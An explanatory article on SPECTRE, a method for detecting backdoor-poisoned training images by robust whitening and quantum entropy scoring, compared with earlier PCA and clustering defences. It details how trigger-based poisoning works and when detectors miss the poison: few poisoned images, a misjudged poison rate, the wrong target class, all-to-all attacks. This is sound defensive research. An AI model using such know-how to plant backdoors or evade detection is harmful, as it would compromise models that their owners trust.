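# SPECTRE: detecting backdoor training examples by robust whitening, and how well it has held up

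## Backdoor poisoning and the detectors that came before SPECTRE

SPECTRE (Spectral Poison ExCision Through Robust Estimation) is a method for finding and deleting training examples that an attacker has planted to give a neural network a hidden behaviour, so that the network's owner can retrain it on the rest. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, presented it as an improvement on earlier detectors that miss planted examples when there are few of them. Its results since then have been mixed. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, found that it removed at least 99% of the planted images under seven of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but none under four of nine attacks on a set of traffic signs.

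### The attack and the threat model

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the trained model gives a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* with networks that performed well on the user's validation data but badly on inputs chosen by the attacker.

The usual example uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. The attacker takes some pictures of trucks, sets one pixel at a fixed position to a fixed colour, labels the pictures "deer" and adds them to the training set. Because the coloured pixel appears with the label "deer", the network learns it as a sign of deer alongside the real ones. The network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but it will probably classify a truck with the pixel as "deer", the target class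 of this attack.

Very few poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor. With 250 planted trucks, Hayase and colleagues measured 92% accuracy on ordinary test images, while the network classified 89% of test images with the trigger as deer. With 125, it still classified 63% of them as deer. A small patch can be a more effective trigger than a single pixel. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) used a patch to poison 0.3% of CIFAR-10, and the network assigned every triggered test image to the target class. Its clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as an unpoisoned network's. An owner who checks only the accuracy on ordinary images therefore has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

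Anyone who looked at a truck labelled "deer" would see that the label was wrong. Some attackers avoid this with clean-label attacks, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as attacks where the poisoned images keep plausible labels and the attacker manipulates the network's internal representations instead.

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do, comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). The attacker has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training method, but the defender trains the network and can inspect every training example and every activation. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or which examples are poisoned. Hayase and colleagues also assume that the defender has no verified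 clean data, which rules out several other defences, such as retraining a suspect network on trusted examples to remove the backdoor. Whether this assumption is realistic is debatable. Qi and colleagues give their own defender between 250 and 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, and point out that a defender could take and label the photographs personally. Doing so would take more work for a web-scale dataset with thousands of categories.

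### Measuring the poison and the defence

Papers measure the amount of poison in two ways, which differ by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10. The dataset poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the whole training set. The class poison ratio, which Hayase and colleagues write as ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean examples with the target label. For example, 150 poisoned images are 0.3% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 3% of a 5,000-image class. Dividing the dataset rate by the target class's share of the dataset, here one tenth, gives ε.

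There is a related quantity that matters for detection, the share of the target class that is poisoned once the attacker has finished. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, gives it as p/(q + p), where p is the dataset poison rate and q is the target class's original fraction of the dataset. For small amounts of poison it is nearly equal to ε, but the two come apart as the poison grows:

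| Poisoned images | Dataset poison rate | Class poison ratio (ε) | Poisoned share of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 3% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 100% | 50% |

The table's figures apply when the attacker alters existing images, which keeps the total at 50,000. If the attacker adds new images instead, the dataset rate is slightly lower.

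Qi and colleagues formally define three rates that describe how an attack and a defence perform. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, drawn from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target class. The detection rate is the share of poisoned training examples that the defence removes. The false removal rate is the share of clean training examples that it removes. A high detection rate means little without the false removal rate, because deleting the whole dataset would also remove every poisoned example.

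### Representations, covariance and principal directions

The detectors look for poisoned images in a network's representations rather than in the pixels. Tran and colleagues found the signal in the pixels too weak, because photographs of one class already differ greatly from each other. When an image passes through a network, each hidden layer turns it into a list of numbers, called activations, and the list from one late layer serves as the image's representation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, this list has 4,096 entries, so each image becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

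Training tends to separate poisoned images from clean ones in that space. The network is trained to label a marked truck "deer", and the pixel is the best predictor of that label, so training favors amplifying the pixel's effect even though it is almost invisible in the image. The network labels a real deer using different features, so its activations differ from those of the marked truck.

The covariance matrix describes how a cloud of such points is spread out. Let h be the representation of one example and μ the average representation over the class. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the class. For any direction v of length one, vᵀΣv is the variance of the points along v, which measures how widely they scatter in that direction. The direction with the largest variance is the top principal direction. Each later principal direction has the largest variance among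 the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

A group of poisoned examples changes this matrix in a predictable way. Suppose that a share s of the class is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Then the covariance of the mixture is

Σ(all) = (1 − s) Σ(clean) + s Σ(poisoned) + s(1 − s) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance along Δ, the line that joins the two groups, and this added variance is the spectral signature. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added marked planes to the bird images. The average representation, which had a length of 79, moved by only about 6 units, but the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the top principal direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. With marked cars among the cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

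The formula also explains why detectors examine one class at a time. All the poisoned examples carry the target label, so in the 150-image case they make up 2.9% of the deer but only 0.3% of the whole dataset, and the formula multiplies the signature by this fraction, s. Pooling the classes would also add the differences between deer, ships and frogs, which the network has learned to make large.

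### The PCA defence

Tran and colleagues turned the signature into a detector, often called Spectral Signatures in later work and the PCA defence here, after principal component analysis. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and supplies an upper bound εn on the number of poisoned examples, where n is the number of clean examples in the target class. Then, for each class:

1. Compute the representation of every example with that label, and subtract the class average from each.
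2. Find the top principal direction v of the centred representations.
3. Give each example the score (v · (h − μ))², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Remove the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores.

After processing all the classes, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images. The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin. If 250 images are poisoned, the method deletes 375 from each class, or 3,750 from CIFAR-10 as a whole, because the defender does not know which class is the target. Even if the deleted images include all 250 poisoned ones, the other 3,500 are clean, a false removal rate of 7%.

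This worked well in the original tests, whose main results cover eight combinations of trigger and class pair on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images, the defence left at most 7 behind. With 250, it left none in four cases, and 7, 10, 24 and 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was within about one percentage point of an unpoisoned network's, even where 57 poisoned images remained, so a defence can evidently remove the backdoor without removing all the poison.

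Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the top direction is enough. If neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/s, then some cut-off along the top principal direction separates them, with less than a share s of either group on the wrong side. The condition is demanding, since the averages must lie about 11σ apart at a poisoned share of 5% and more than 15σ apart at 2.5%. It is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. Still, the required distance grows as s shrinks, which suggests that small attacks will be harder to detect.

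### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a second detector the same year. It groups the last hidden layer's activations by label, reduces each class to ten dimensions and splits it into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and updates the centres until they settle. If a class contains poison, one cluster should hold the poisoned examples and the other the clean ones.

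K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes, so the defender has to decide afterwards which cluster, if either, is poisoned. The most reliable test that Chen and colleagues found is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. The new network will mostly classify clean deer as deer and marked trucks as trucks. A test that needs less computation is to compare the sizes of the two clusters, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half and poisoned ones did not.

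Neither step needs trusted data, and detection was close to perfect on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. But those experiments used a lot of poison, between 10% and 33% of a class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that the two groups do not separate well on CIFAR-10 with the single-pixel trigger. Hayase and colleagues tested clustering against the marked trucks and even gave it an oracle that always identified the more heavily poisoned cluster. With a removal budget of 1.5εn, clustering caught 375 of 500 poisoned images, but only 54 of 250 and 11 of 125.

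A large amount of poison can be as hard to detect as a small amount. When Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, so that half the target class was poisoned, a version of clustering that flags only minority clusters caught nothing. The PCA score ranked a poisoned example above a clean one only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both detectors, like SPECTRE, assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples of a class occupy different regions of representation space. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every detector must assume something about the data or the attack, because the task is not well defined otherwise. It also argues that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

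### When the top direction is the wrong one

The PCA defence works only if the poisoned examples are separable from the clean ones along the top principal direction of the combined data, which may have nothing to do with the attack. Images of deer, for example, differ in pose, background and lighting. If the network's representation varies strongly along one of these features, the top direction will follow that feature, and the highest scores will go to unusual but clean images of deer.

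A made-up two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, and 125 poisoned examples among 5,000 clean ones sit 8 units away along the narrow axis. At eight clean standard deviations, they are conspicuous along that axis. But there are so few of them that they raise its variance only from 1 to about 2.5, while the variance along the wide axis is 100. The PCA defence therefore scores every example along the wide axis, where the poisoned ones look ordinary.

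Hayase and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. In one attack, the poisoned examples were indistinguishable from the clean ones when projected onto the top two principal directions. The representations had a smaller variance on the plane that best separated the two groups. The PCA defence removed 471 of 500 marked trucks and 103 of 250, but none of 125. In the last case, every image it deleted was a genuine deer, and the attack success rate after retraining was 83%, compared with 63% with no defence.

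These figures are worse than the original ones for the same number of poisoned images, and the choice of classes probably explains part of the gap. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the single-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes, the PCA defence removed between 195 and 491 of 500 poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images, it removed 94 for one pair and 15 or fewer for each of the other eight. Tran and colleagues had tested whether natural variation within a class would defeat the defence by merging cats and dogs into a single class of "pets". The defence still removed every marked car from that class, so a varied class does not always defeat it. However, their attacks used at least 250 poisoned images, and the defence fails most completely with fewer.

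In the two-dimensional example, dividing each axis by its clean standard deviation solves the problem. The variance along the wide axis shrinks to 1 while the variance along the narrow one stays at 2.5, so the top direction now points at the poison. This rescaling is called whitening. It requires the covariance of the clean examples, which the defender has to estimate from data that the attacker has already contaminated.

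## How SPECTRE whitens the data and scores each example

Hayase and colleagues estimate the covariance of the clean data with a method from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly corrupted data. They use this estimate to whiten all the examples in the target class, then rank them by an outlier score that combines many directions.

### The steps in order

As in the PCA defence, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data and records each image's representation. The defender also supplies an assumed class poison ratio ε, while two search procedures choose the target class and the number of dimensions, k. For the target class, SPECTRE then has six steps:

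1. Compute the average representation of the class and subtract it from every example.
2. Find the k directions along which the centred data vary most, and keep only each example's coordinates along those directions.
3. From these coordinates, estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples, using a method that tolerates a share ε of corrupted points.
4. Whiten every example h, whether clean or poisoned: h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
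5. Give every whitened example a quantum entropy (QUE) score.
6. Remove the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores.

Finally, the defender retrains from scratch on the remaining images.

SPECTRE takes its first and last steps and the retraining from the PCA defence, but it deletes images only from the class it has identified as the target. If the defender assumes there are 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removes about 190 images from CIFAR-10, while the PCA defence removes almost 1,900.

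### Why the data must first lose most of their dimensions

For representations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, which the defender must estimate from only about 5,000 examples. Robust estimation needs even more examples than ordinary estimation, because the number it needs grows with the square of the dimension. With k = 50 dimensions, the matrix has 1,275 distinct numbers.

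SPECTRE computes the k directions from the contaminated data. The poison adds variance along its own direction, which makes SPECTRE somewhat more likely to keep that direction. But if it still ranks below the top k, the projection discards the signal and no later step can recover it.

Hayase and colleagues considered two refinements, but neither improved the results in practice. One was to find the directions with a robust form of principal component analysis. The other was to split the class into two groups and project each group onto directions computed from the other, so that no example would be scored using directions fitted to it.

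### Whitening with the right covariance

The two-dimensional example, with clean variances of 100 along the wide axis and 1 along the narrow one, shows what the estimate has to achieve. Suppose now that the 125 poisoned examples are closer to the 5,000 clean ones than before, only 5 units away along the narrow axis, and have the same spread as the clean examples. They make up 2.4% of the class, so the variance along the narrow axis is

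1 + 0.024 × 0.976 × 5² ≈ 1.6.

The PCA defence would again pick the wide axis.

Whitening with the clean covariance changes the variance to 1 along the wide axis and 1.6 along the narrow axis, so the narrow axis becomes the top principal direction. The average poisoned example lies five standard deviations from the average clean one along this axis.

The obvious shortcut is to whiten with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, poison included. But then the defender divides the narrow axis by √1.6, and both variances become exactly 1. The same happens for any dataset, because

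Σ(all)^(−1/2) Σ(all) Σ(all)^(−1/2) = I,

where I is the identity matrix, the covariance of data with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The poisoned examples have not moved back among the clean ones, and still lie about four standard deviations away along the narrow axis. But the covariance no longer gives any reason to choose that axis over another. With two axes the defender could simply try both, but with 50 dimensions there are infinitely many directions to try.

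An imperfect estimate gives a result between these two cases. If the estimated variance of the narrow axis is 1.3, because the estimate includes some of the poison, the whitened variance is only about 1.2. Errors along other axes matter too. If the estimate for a harmless axis is 0.6 when the true clean variance is 1, whitening inflates the variance along that axis to about 1.7, which is more than the 1.2 along the narrow axis.

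Hayase and colleagues plotted real representations to check whether the robust estimate was good enough. They used an m-way attack, in which the attacker divides the poisoned images into m groups, gives each group its own trigger, and uses all m triggers together at test time. With three trigger pixels and 500 poisoned images, the poisoned and clean examples overlapped along each of the top eight principal directions before whitening. The top direction separated them after whitening with the true covariance of the clean examples, which only the experimenters knew. The poisoned and clean examples were still separable when the robust estimate replaced the true covariance. This is direct evidence that whitening with the robust estimate can work on a real network, though only for one attack with a fairly large amount of poison.

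### Estimating the clean covariance

Robust estimation is easy in one dimension. An attacker can move a sample's mean and variance arbitrarily far with a few extreme values, but those values hardly affect the median or the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). Both have natural counterparts in many dimensions, but these are hard to compute, and approximations to them get worse as the dimension grows.

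SPECTRE uses the estimator from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017), which assumes that the clean data roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. It allows for an attacker who can inspect all the data and replace a share ε of the points with anything. The estimator repeatedly finds a one-dimensional quantity whose values are more spread out than Gaussian data would allow, and discards the points with the most extreme values.

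Estimating a covariance normally requires the mean, which the attacker may also have shifted, so the procedure first removes the mean. It splits the examples into two halves, pairs each example with one from the other half, and replaces each pair with the difference between its members, divided by √2. The subtraction cancels the means but doubles the covariance, and dividing by √2 restores the covariance to its original size. Pairing also increases the fraction of corrupted data, because one poisoned member is enough to corrupt a pair. In the two-dimensional example, poison makes up 2.4% of the examples but affects about 4.8% of the pairs.

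The covariance loop then works on these differences:

1. Compute their ordinary covariance Σ′. If any points are extremely far out when measured against Σ′, discard them and start again.
2. Whiten the points with Σ′.
3. Consider all quadratic polynomials of the whitened coordinates that would have mean 0 and variance 1 if the data were Gaussian. Find the one whose variance on the actual data is largest.
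4. If that variance is close enough to 1, stop and return Σ′ as the estimate.
5. Otherwise, compute the polynomial's value for every point, discard the points whose values lie too far from the median value, and return to step 1.

The polynomials have the form p(y) = (yᵀAy − tr A)/√2, where y is a whitened point, A is a symmetric matrix whose squared entries add up to 1, and tr A is the sum of its diagonal entries. If A projects onto a single axis, the polynomial is (t² − 1)/√2, where t is the point's coordinate along that axis, so it is large when t is far from zero in either direction.

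The loop needs these polynomials because step 2 whitens the data with the contaminated covariance, which makes all the variances equal to 1, so they can't reveal the poison. The variance of a quadratic polynomial still can, because it depends on the fourth powers of the coordinates, and a small group of distant points affects fourth powers much more than squares. In the example, the polynomial for the narrow axis has a variance of about 2.25 on the paired data, compared with 1 for Gaussian data, so the loop would select this polynomial and cut off its tail.

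The best polynomial corresponds to the top eigenvector of a matrix of fourth moments, so finding it requires no search. This matrix has k⁴ entries, or 100 million for k = 100, so Hayase and colleagues avoid building it. They compute only its products with individual vectors, which is all a standard eigenvector routine requires, and they report that this made the procedure several orders of magnitude faster.

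Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of the theoretical algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases. The worked example suggests that the cutoff is too high. The theoretical rule never cuts at a value below 10 ln(1/ε), which is about 37 for ε = 2.5%, but a pair with one poisoned member typically has a value of only about 5. Their practical version adjusts the cutoff by trial and error until it discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. The pseudocode in the SPECTRE paper uses the theoretical rule, so someone who implements the method from that pseudocode alone may have to tune this step.

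Once the loop has returned Σ̂, the procedure uses it to whiten the original, unpaired examples, then estimates their mean with a similar but simpler loop that needs only variances. This loop finds the direction whose variance differs most from 1, discards the points too far out along it, and repeats until no direction's variance differs much from 1. The average of the remaining points, converted back to the original scale, is μ̂. Diakonikolas and colleagues got better results when they measured distances from the median along each direction, since the poison can pull the mean towards itself.

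With Gaussian clean data and enough examples, both estimates are provably close to the true values. Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested the covariance estimator on synthetic data with 5% corruption and up to 100 dimensions. Its error was almost the same as that of the ordinary covariance computed from the clean points alone. In high dimensions the difference was around 0.0001, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the closest competitor. These conditions were easier than those SPECTRE faces, because the clean data were Gaussian and there were 10,000 points at 50 dimensions, about twice as many as in a CIFAR-10 class.

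The test on real data is closer to SPECTRE's situation. It used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions, with artificial noise points added. The filter removed most of the noise but also some of the real data, particularly from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, so a robust method could reasonably treat them as outliers.

In a class of deer images, the filter could also discard rare kinds of deer. SPECTRE still whitens and scores every example, including those the filter discarded, so an unusual deer may remain in the final training set. But if the filter discards the unusual deer, it underestimates the clean variance along the directions in which they differ from the rest, and whitening then inflates those directions.

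### Where the QUE score comes from

After whitening, the defender must convert each example's k coordinates into a single score. One option, used by the PCA defence, is the squared distance along the top principal direction. Another is the squared length of the whole vector, which weights all directions equally.

In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) developed a score between these two while working on a faster way to estimate a mean from corrupted data. Filters that use only the top direction can be slow, because an attacker can spread the outliers over many perpendicular directions, which the filter must then handle one at a time. Scoring by the top direction also misses any outliers at right angles to it. Squared length can miss a group of points that share an unusual shift in one direction but aren't noticeably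 longer than clean points, especially in high dimensions.

Their solution is to spread the weight over all the directions that have unusually large variance. They represent the weights by a matrix U with no negative eigenvalues and with eigenvalues that add up to 1. Its eigenvectors are directions, and its eigenvalues are the weights on them. They choose the U that maximises

α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U).

Here Σ is the covariance of the data, and ⟨U, Σ⟩ is the average variance across directions, weighted by U. This term is largest when all the weight is on the direction with the most variance. The entropy of the weights, S(U) = −tr(U log U), is largest when they are equal. The parameter α sets the balance between the two terms. The solution is U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ), where exp is the matrix exponential. The score of an example is then (h − μ)ᵀU(h − μ), where μ is the mean of the data. The "quantum" in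 the name refers to S(U), the von Neumann entropy from quantum mechanics, and the method runs on ordinary computers.

Dong and colleagues tested the score on synthetic data, on word representations and on CIFAR-10 images with artificial dead pixels. For a wide range of α, it ranked outliers above normal points more reliably than squared length or the top direction did. They recommended α = 4 as a rule of thumb. At least 10% of their images were outliers, a much larger share than most backdoor attacks produce, and they scored the raw pixel values without a neural network.

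They also found that the score needs whitened data, for the same reason that the PCA defence fails without whitening. They whitened the images with the covariance of about 5,000 other CIFAR-10 images known to be clean. A defender in SPECTRE's threat model has no such images, so SPECTRE uses the robust estimate instead. Combining that estimate with the score is its main addition to the earlier work.

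### The score in SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues changed the formula slightly. Let Σ̃ be the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over all the whitened examples, and let ‖Σ̃‖ be its largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the variance along the top direction. The score of example i is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

This is easier to read one direction at a time. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ̃, λ₂ the next largest, and so on, each with its own principal direction. The score is a weighted average of the example's squared coordinates along these directions, and the weight of direction j is proportional to

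exp(α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)).

If α = 0, all the weights are equal, and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the top direction.

Suppose k = 50 and the poison has raised the variance to 1.6 along one direction, while the other 49 have variance 1. With α = 4, that direction gets a weight proportional to e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and each of the others gets a weight proportional to 1, so it receives 54.6/(54.6 + 49), or about 53%, of the total weight. It would receive 2% with α = 0, 13% with α = 2 and 98% with α = 8.

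These weights make a large difference to detection. If the whitened data are Gaussian and the 125 poisoned examples are shifted by 5 along the top direction, removing the 187 highest-scoring examples with α = 0 would remove only about 70 of the poisoned ones, because random variation along the other 49 directions hides much of the shift. With α = 4, it would remove about 124.

Scoring by the top direction alone would do equally well here, since the whole signal lies in one direction, but it would do worse if the poison were spread across several. For instance, if a second direction had a variance of 1.55, scoring by the top direction alone would give it no weight, while the QUE score with α = 4 would give it 28% of the weight and the top direction 39%.

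Hayase and colleagues' change to the formula makes the score more sensitive to a weak signal. In their outlier experiments, Dong and colleagues had divided the covariance by its largest eigenvalue without subtracting 1. With that formula and α = 4, the top direction in the 50-dimensional example would get only about 8% of the weight. In SPECTRE's version, the top direction always gets e⁴ times the weight of a direction with variance 1, even if its own variance is only 1.06. This helps with small attacks, which add little variance, but the top direction gets the same emphasis if its excess variance comes from chance or an error in the covariance estimate.

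### How the choice of α affects detection

Hayase and colleagues compared five values of α on three pixel attacks against CIFAR-10. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after SPECTRE removed the 1.5εn highest-scoring examples.

| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 (squared length) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ (top direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
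| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No value did better than 4 on any of the three attacks, and Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 in all their other experiments. Both extremes failed badly at least once. The smaller differences are less informative, because they trained only one network on each poisoned dataset, and their main results list 13 remaining images for the two-pixel attack, also with α = 4, rather than the 30 in this table. The comparison supports an intermediate value, but it is weak evidence for choosing 4 over 2 or 8.

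Squared length did poorly on the three-pixel attack because it counts all directions equally. After whitening, the 62 poisoned images had high variance along one direction and relatively low variance along all the others. The clean images had inflated variance along several directions, as one would expect from an imperfect covariance estimate. Many clean images therefore scored higher than poisoned ones, and 22 poisoned images remained.

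In the one-pixel attack with 500 images, by contrast, the signal was strong and the poisoned images varied widely along many directions. As a result, the top principal direction was 35.7 degrees away from the direction between the clean and poisoned averages, and it did not separate the groups on its own. Squared length missed only three poisoned images, because they were far from the centre in so many directions.

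Whitening can make detection worse if the score used afterwards is poorly chosen. Without whitening, the PCA defence left 29 poisoned images undetected on the same one-pixel attack. Whitening and then scoring along the top direction left 118, while whitening and then using the QUE score with α = 4 left none.

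## What the method must be told: dimension, target class and poison rate

SPECTRE searches for the number of dimensions k and the target class, but both searches depend on the class poison ratio ε, which the defender must supply because the algorithm does not estimate it.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

A weak attack adds little variance, so the direction that separates the poisoned examples may rank low among the principal directions. When Hayase and colleagues planted 31 images with a two-pixel trigger, SPECTRE worked well only when k was at least 85.

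In a clean-label attack with 500 images, by contrast, k had to be 55 or less, and detection could fail completely at k = 60. The attack used pictures of deer that an image generator had made harder to recognise, with a small black-and-white patch in each corner. Hayase and colleagues attribute the failure at higher k to the clean data, whose representations have more extreme values along the lower-ranked directions than a Gaussian distribution would produce. The robust estimator cannot handle these values with only a few thousand examples.

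The defender can't simply try each k and see which one removes the most poison, because the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Algorithm 3 in the SPECTRE paper uses a substitute that needs no such knowledge:

1. For a given k, run SPECTRE and set aside the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance Σ′ of the remaining examples along the k directions.
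3. Whiten all the examples with Σ′, including the ones set aside.
4. Compute the QUE score of every example and take the average, q.
5. Repeat for every k up to a chosen maximum, and keep the k with the highest q.

The average works as a signal because it equals a weighted average of variances,

q = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_kλ_k,

where λⱼ is the variance of the whitened data along direction j and wⱼ is that direction's share of the QUE weight. If SPECTRE has set aside the poison, Σ′ describes only clean examples, and the poison raises some of the variances above 1. If SPECTRE has missed the poison, Σ′ includes it, and whitening hides it just as the ordinary covariance of the whole class would.

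In the earlier 50-dimensional example, 125 poisoned images raised the variance to 1.6 along one direction, which received 53% of the weight. Setting aside the right images therefore gives q ≈ 1.3. A wrong choice gives slightly more than 1, because deleting any group of extreme examples makes Σ′ too small. If SPECTRE set aside the 187 most extreme clean images along some harmless direction, the whitened variance along it would rise to about 1.24, and q would be about 1.13. The correct choice still gives a higher q, but by a smaller margin than if a wrong choice gave exactly 1.

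The value of q also depends on k. The same poison would give q ≈ 1.45 with 20 dimensions and 1.21 with 100, because more ordinary directions share the weight. Among values of k that capture the poison equally well, the search will therefore tend to pick the smallest, which helps because a large k makes the covariance harder to estimate. The printed pseudocode centres the data to find the k directions but then scores the uncentred data, which is probably an oversight. Implementations should subtract the mean before step 4.

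Hayase and colleagues compared the search with two fixed values of k and with the best k for each attack, which only the experimenters could know:

| Share of poisoned images removed | k = 20 | k = 100 | Algorithm 3 | Best k in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | 76.5% | 86.8% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Worst attack | 0% | 4.0% | 87.1% | 90.3% |

On average, the search came within half a percentage point of the best possible choice, while fixed values of 20 and 100 each missed nearly all the poison in at least one attack. A fixed value between them might have done better, but no single value could have worked for every attack, because one required at least 85 dimensions and another at most 55.

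SPECTRE can find less than 87.1%. In the full results, which also use the search, it removed none of the 31 poisoned images in a three-pixel attack, though that attack had hardly worked to begin with. Small attacks also give the search little information for choosing k. For the 31-image attack with two pixels, Hayase and colleagues plot values of q between roughly 1.2 and 1.6 across the whole range of k, so a modest error in the covariance could change which k the search chooses.

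Simpler detectors have a similar problem with their settings. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (2025) found that the usual settings of the PCA defence are often suboptimal for models of program code.

### Finding the target class

Algorithm 4 runs the search for k on every class and selects the class with the highest value of q. If it tries every k up to 100, it runs SPECTRE 1,000 times on CIFAR-10 and would run it 100,000 times on a dataset with 1,000 classes. The search is practical on CIFAR-10. Hayase and colleagues used about 200 CPU-core hours to run all the defences in all their experiments, and about 100 GPU hours to train the networks.

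The SPECTRE paper reports that Algorithm 4 found the correct target class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. This is a strong result, but the main experiments all used deer as the target class, and the 33% threshold leaves out some attacks that an owner would still want to stop. These include an attack with 31 poisoned images and a faint periodic pattern as the trigger, which succeeded 32% of the time, and a clean-label attack with 62 poisoned images, which succeeded 26% of the time.

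Picking the wrong target class is worse than picking a poor k, because the method then removes only clean images and keeps every poisoned one, so its detection rate is zero. The rate was also zero in several tests on traffic signs, but Qi and colleagues attribute those failures to weaker separation between poisoned and clean representations.

Algorithm 4 also assumes a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images from every class and labels each one as the next class, so every class contains poison. SPECTRE would clean one class and leave the backdoor in the others. A defender could instead run the detection step on every class, but would then delete 1.5εn images from each, as the PCA defence does.

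Algorithm 4 uses the same ε for every class, which also causes problems when classes differ in size, unlike those in CIFAR-10. If an attacker plants 100 images, ε is 5% in a class with 2,000 clean images but 50% in a class with 200. A defender who assumes 5% for both would delete only about 15 images from the smaller class, far too few to remove the 100 planted ones.

The alternative is to assume that every class has the same number of poisoned images and delete 150 from each. A clean class of 200 would then lose three quarters of its images. This would make Σ′ much too small, which would raise the class's q, possibly above that of the real target class.

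### Where the poison rate enters

SPECTRE must be told the poison rate ε, a requirement it takes from earlier work such as the PCA defence. *Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) had already listed knowledge of the poison ratio among the conditions under which existing defences worked.

SPECTRE uses ε directly in two ways. The removal budget is 1.5εn, and ε also determines when the robust estimator stops filtering and how far out a point must lie to be discarded. In the theoretical version, the covariance loop stops when the largest variance of any quadratic polynomial is no more than 1 + Cε ln²(1/ε), where C is an unspecified constant. The lowest permitted cutoff is 10 ln(1/ε). The table shows how these quantities change for a class with 5,000 clean images.

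| Assumed ε | Assumed poisoned images | Tolerance, ε ln²(1/ε) | Lowest cutoff, 10 ln(1/ε) | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.21 | 46 | 75 |
| 2.5% | 125 | 0.34 | 37 | 187 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.53 | 23 | 750 |

A tenfold error in ε changes the tolerance by a factor of 2.5 and the cutoff by a factor of 2, but the budget by a factor of 10. The practical version of the filter is more sensitive to ε than the theoretical one, because the share of points it discards each time is roughly proportional to ε. If ε is too high, the filter will discard clean points that belong to the data's ordinary spread, and whitening will then inflate the directions in which it discarded them.

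The effect on the budget is easier to predict. If the defender assumes 125 poisoned images but the attacker planted 500, SPECTRE can delete only 187 images. Even with a perfect ranking, 313 poisoned images would remain, more than the 250 that gave the one-pixel attack a success rate of 89%. In general, SPECTRE cannot remove all the poison if the assumed number is less than two thirds of the true one. If the estimate is too high, SPECTRE deletes clean images instead. For example, if the defender assumes 500 poisoned images and there are only 62, it deletes at least 688 clean ones, about 14% of the class.

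Because Algorithms 3 and 4 run SPECTRE at every step, a wrong ε can also lead to the wrong k or the wrong class. These errors could compound, but the original experiments don't show whether they do, because Hayase and colleagues always set the budget at 1.5 times the number of images they had planted.

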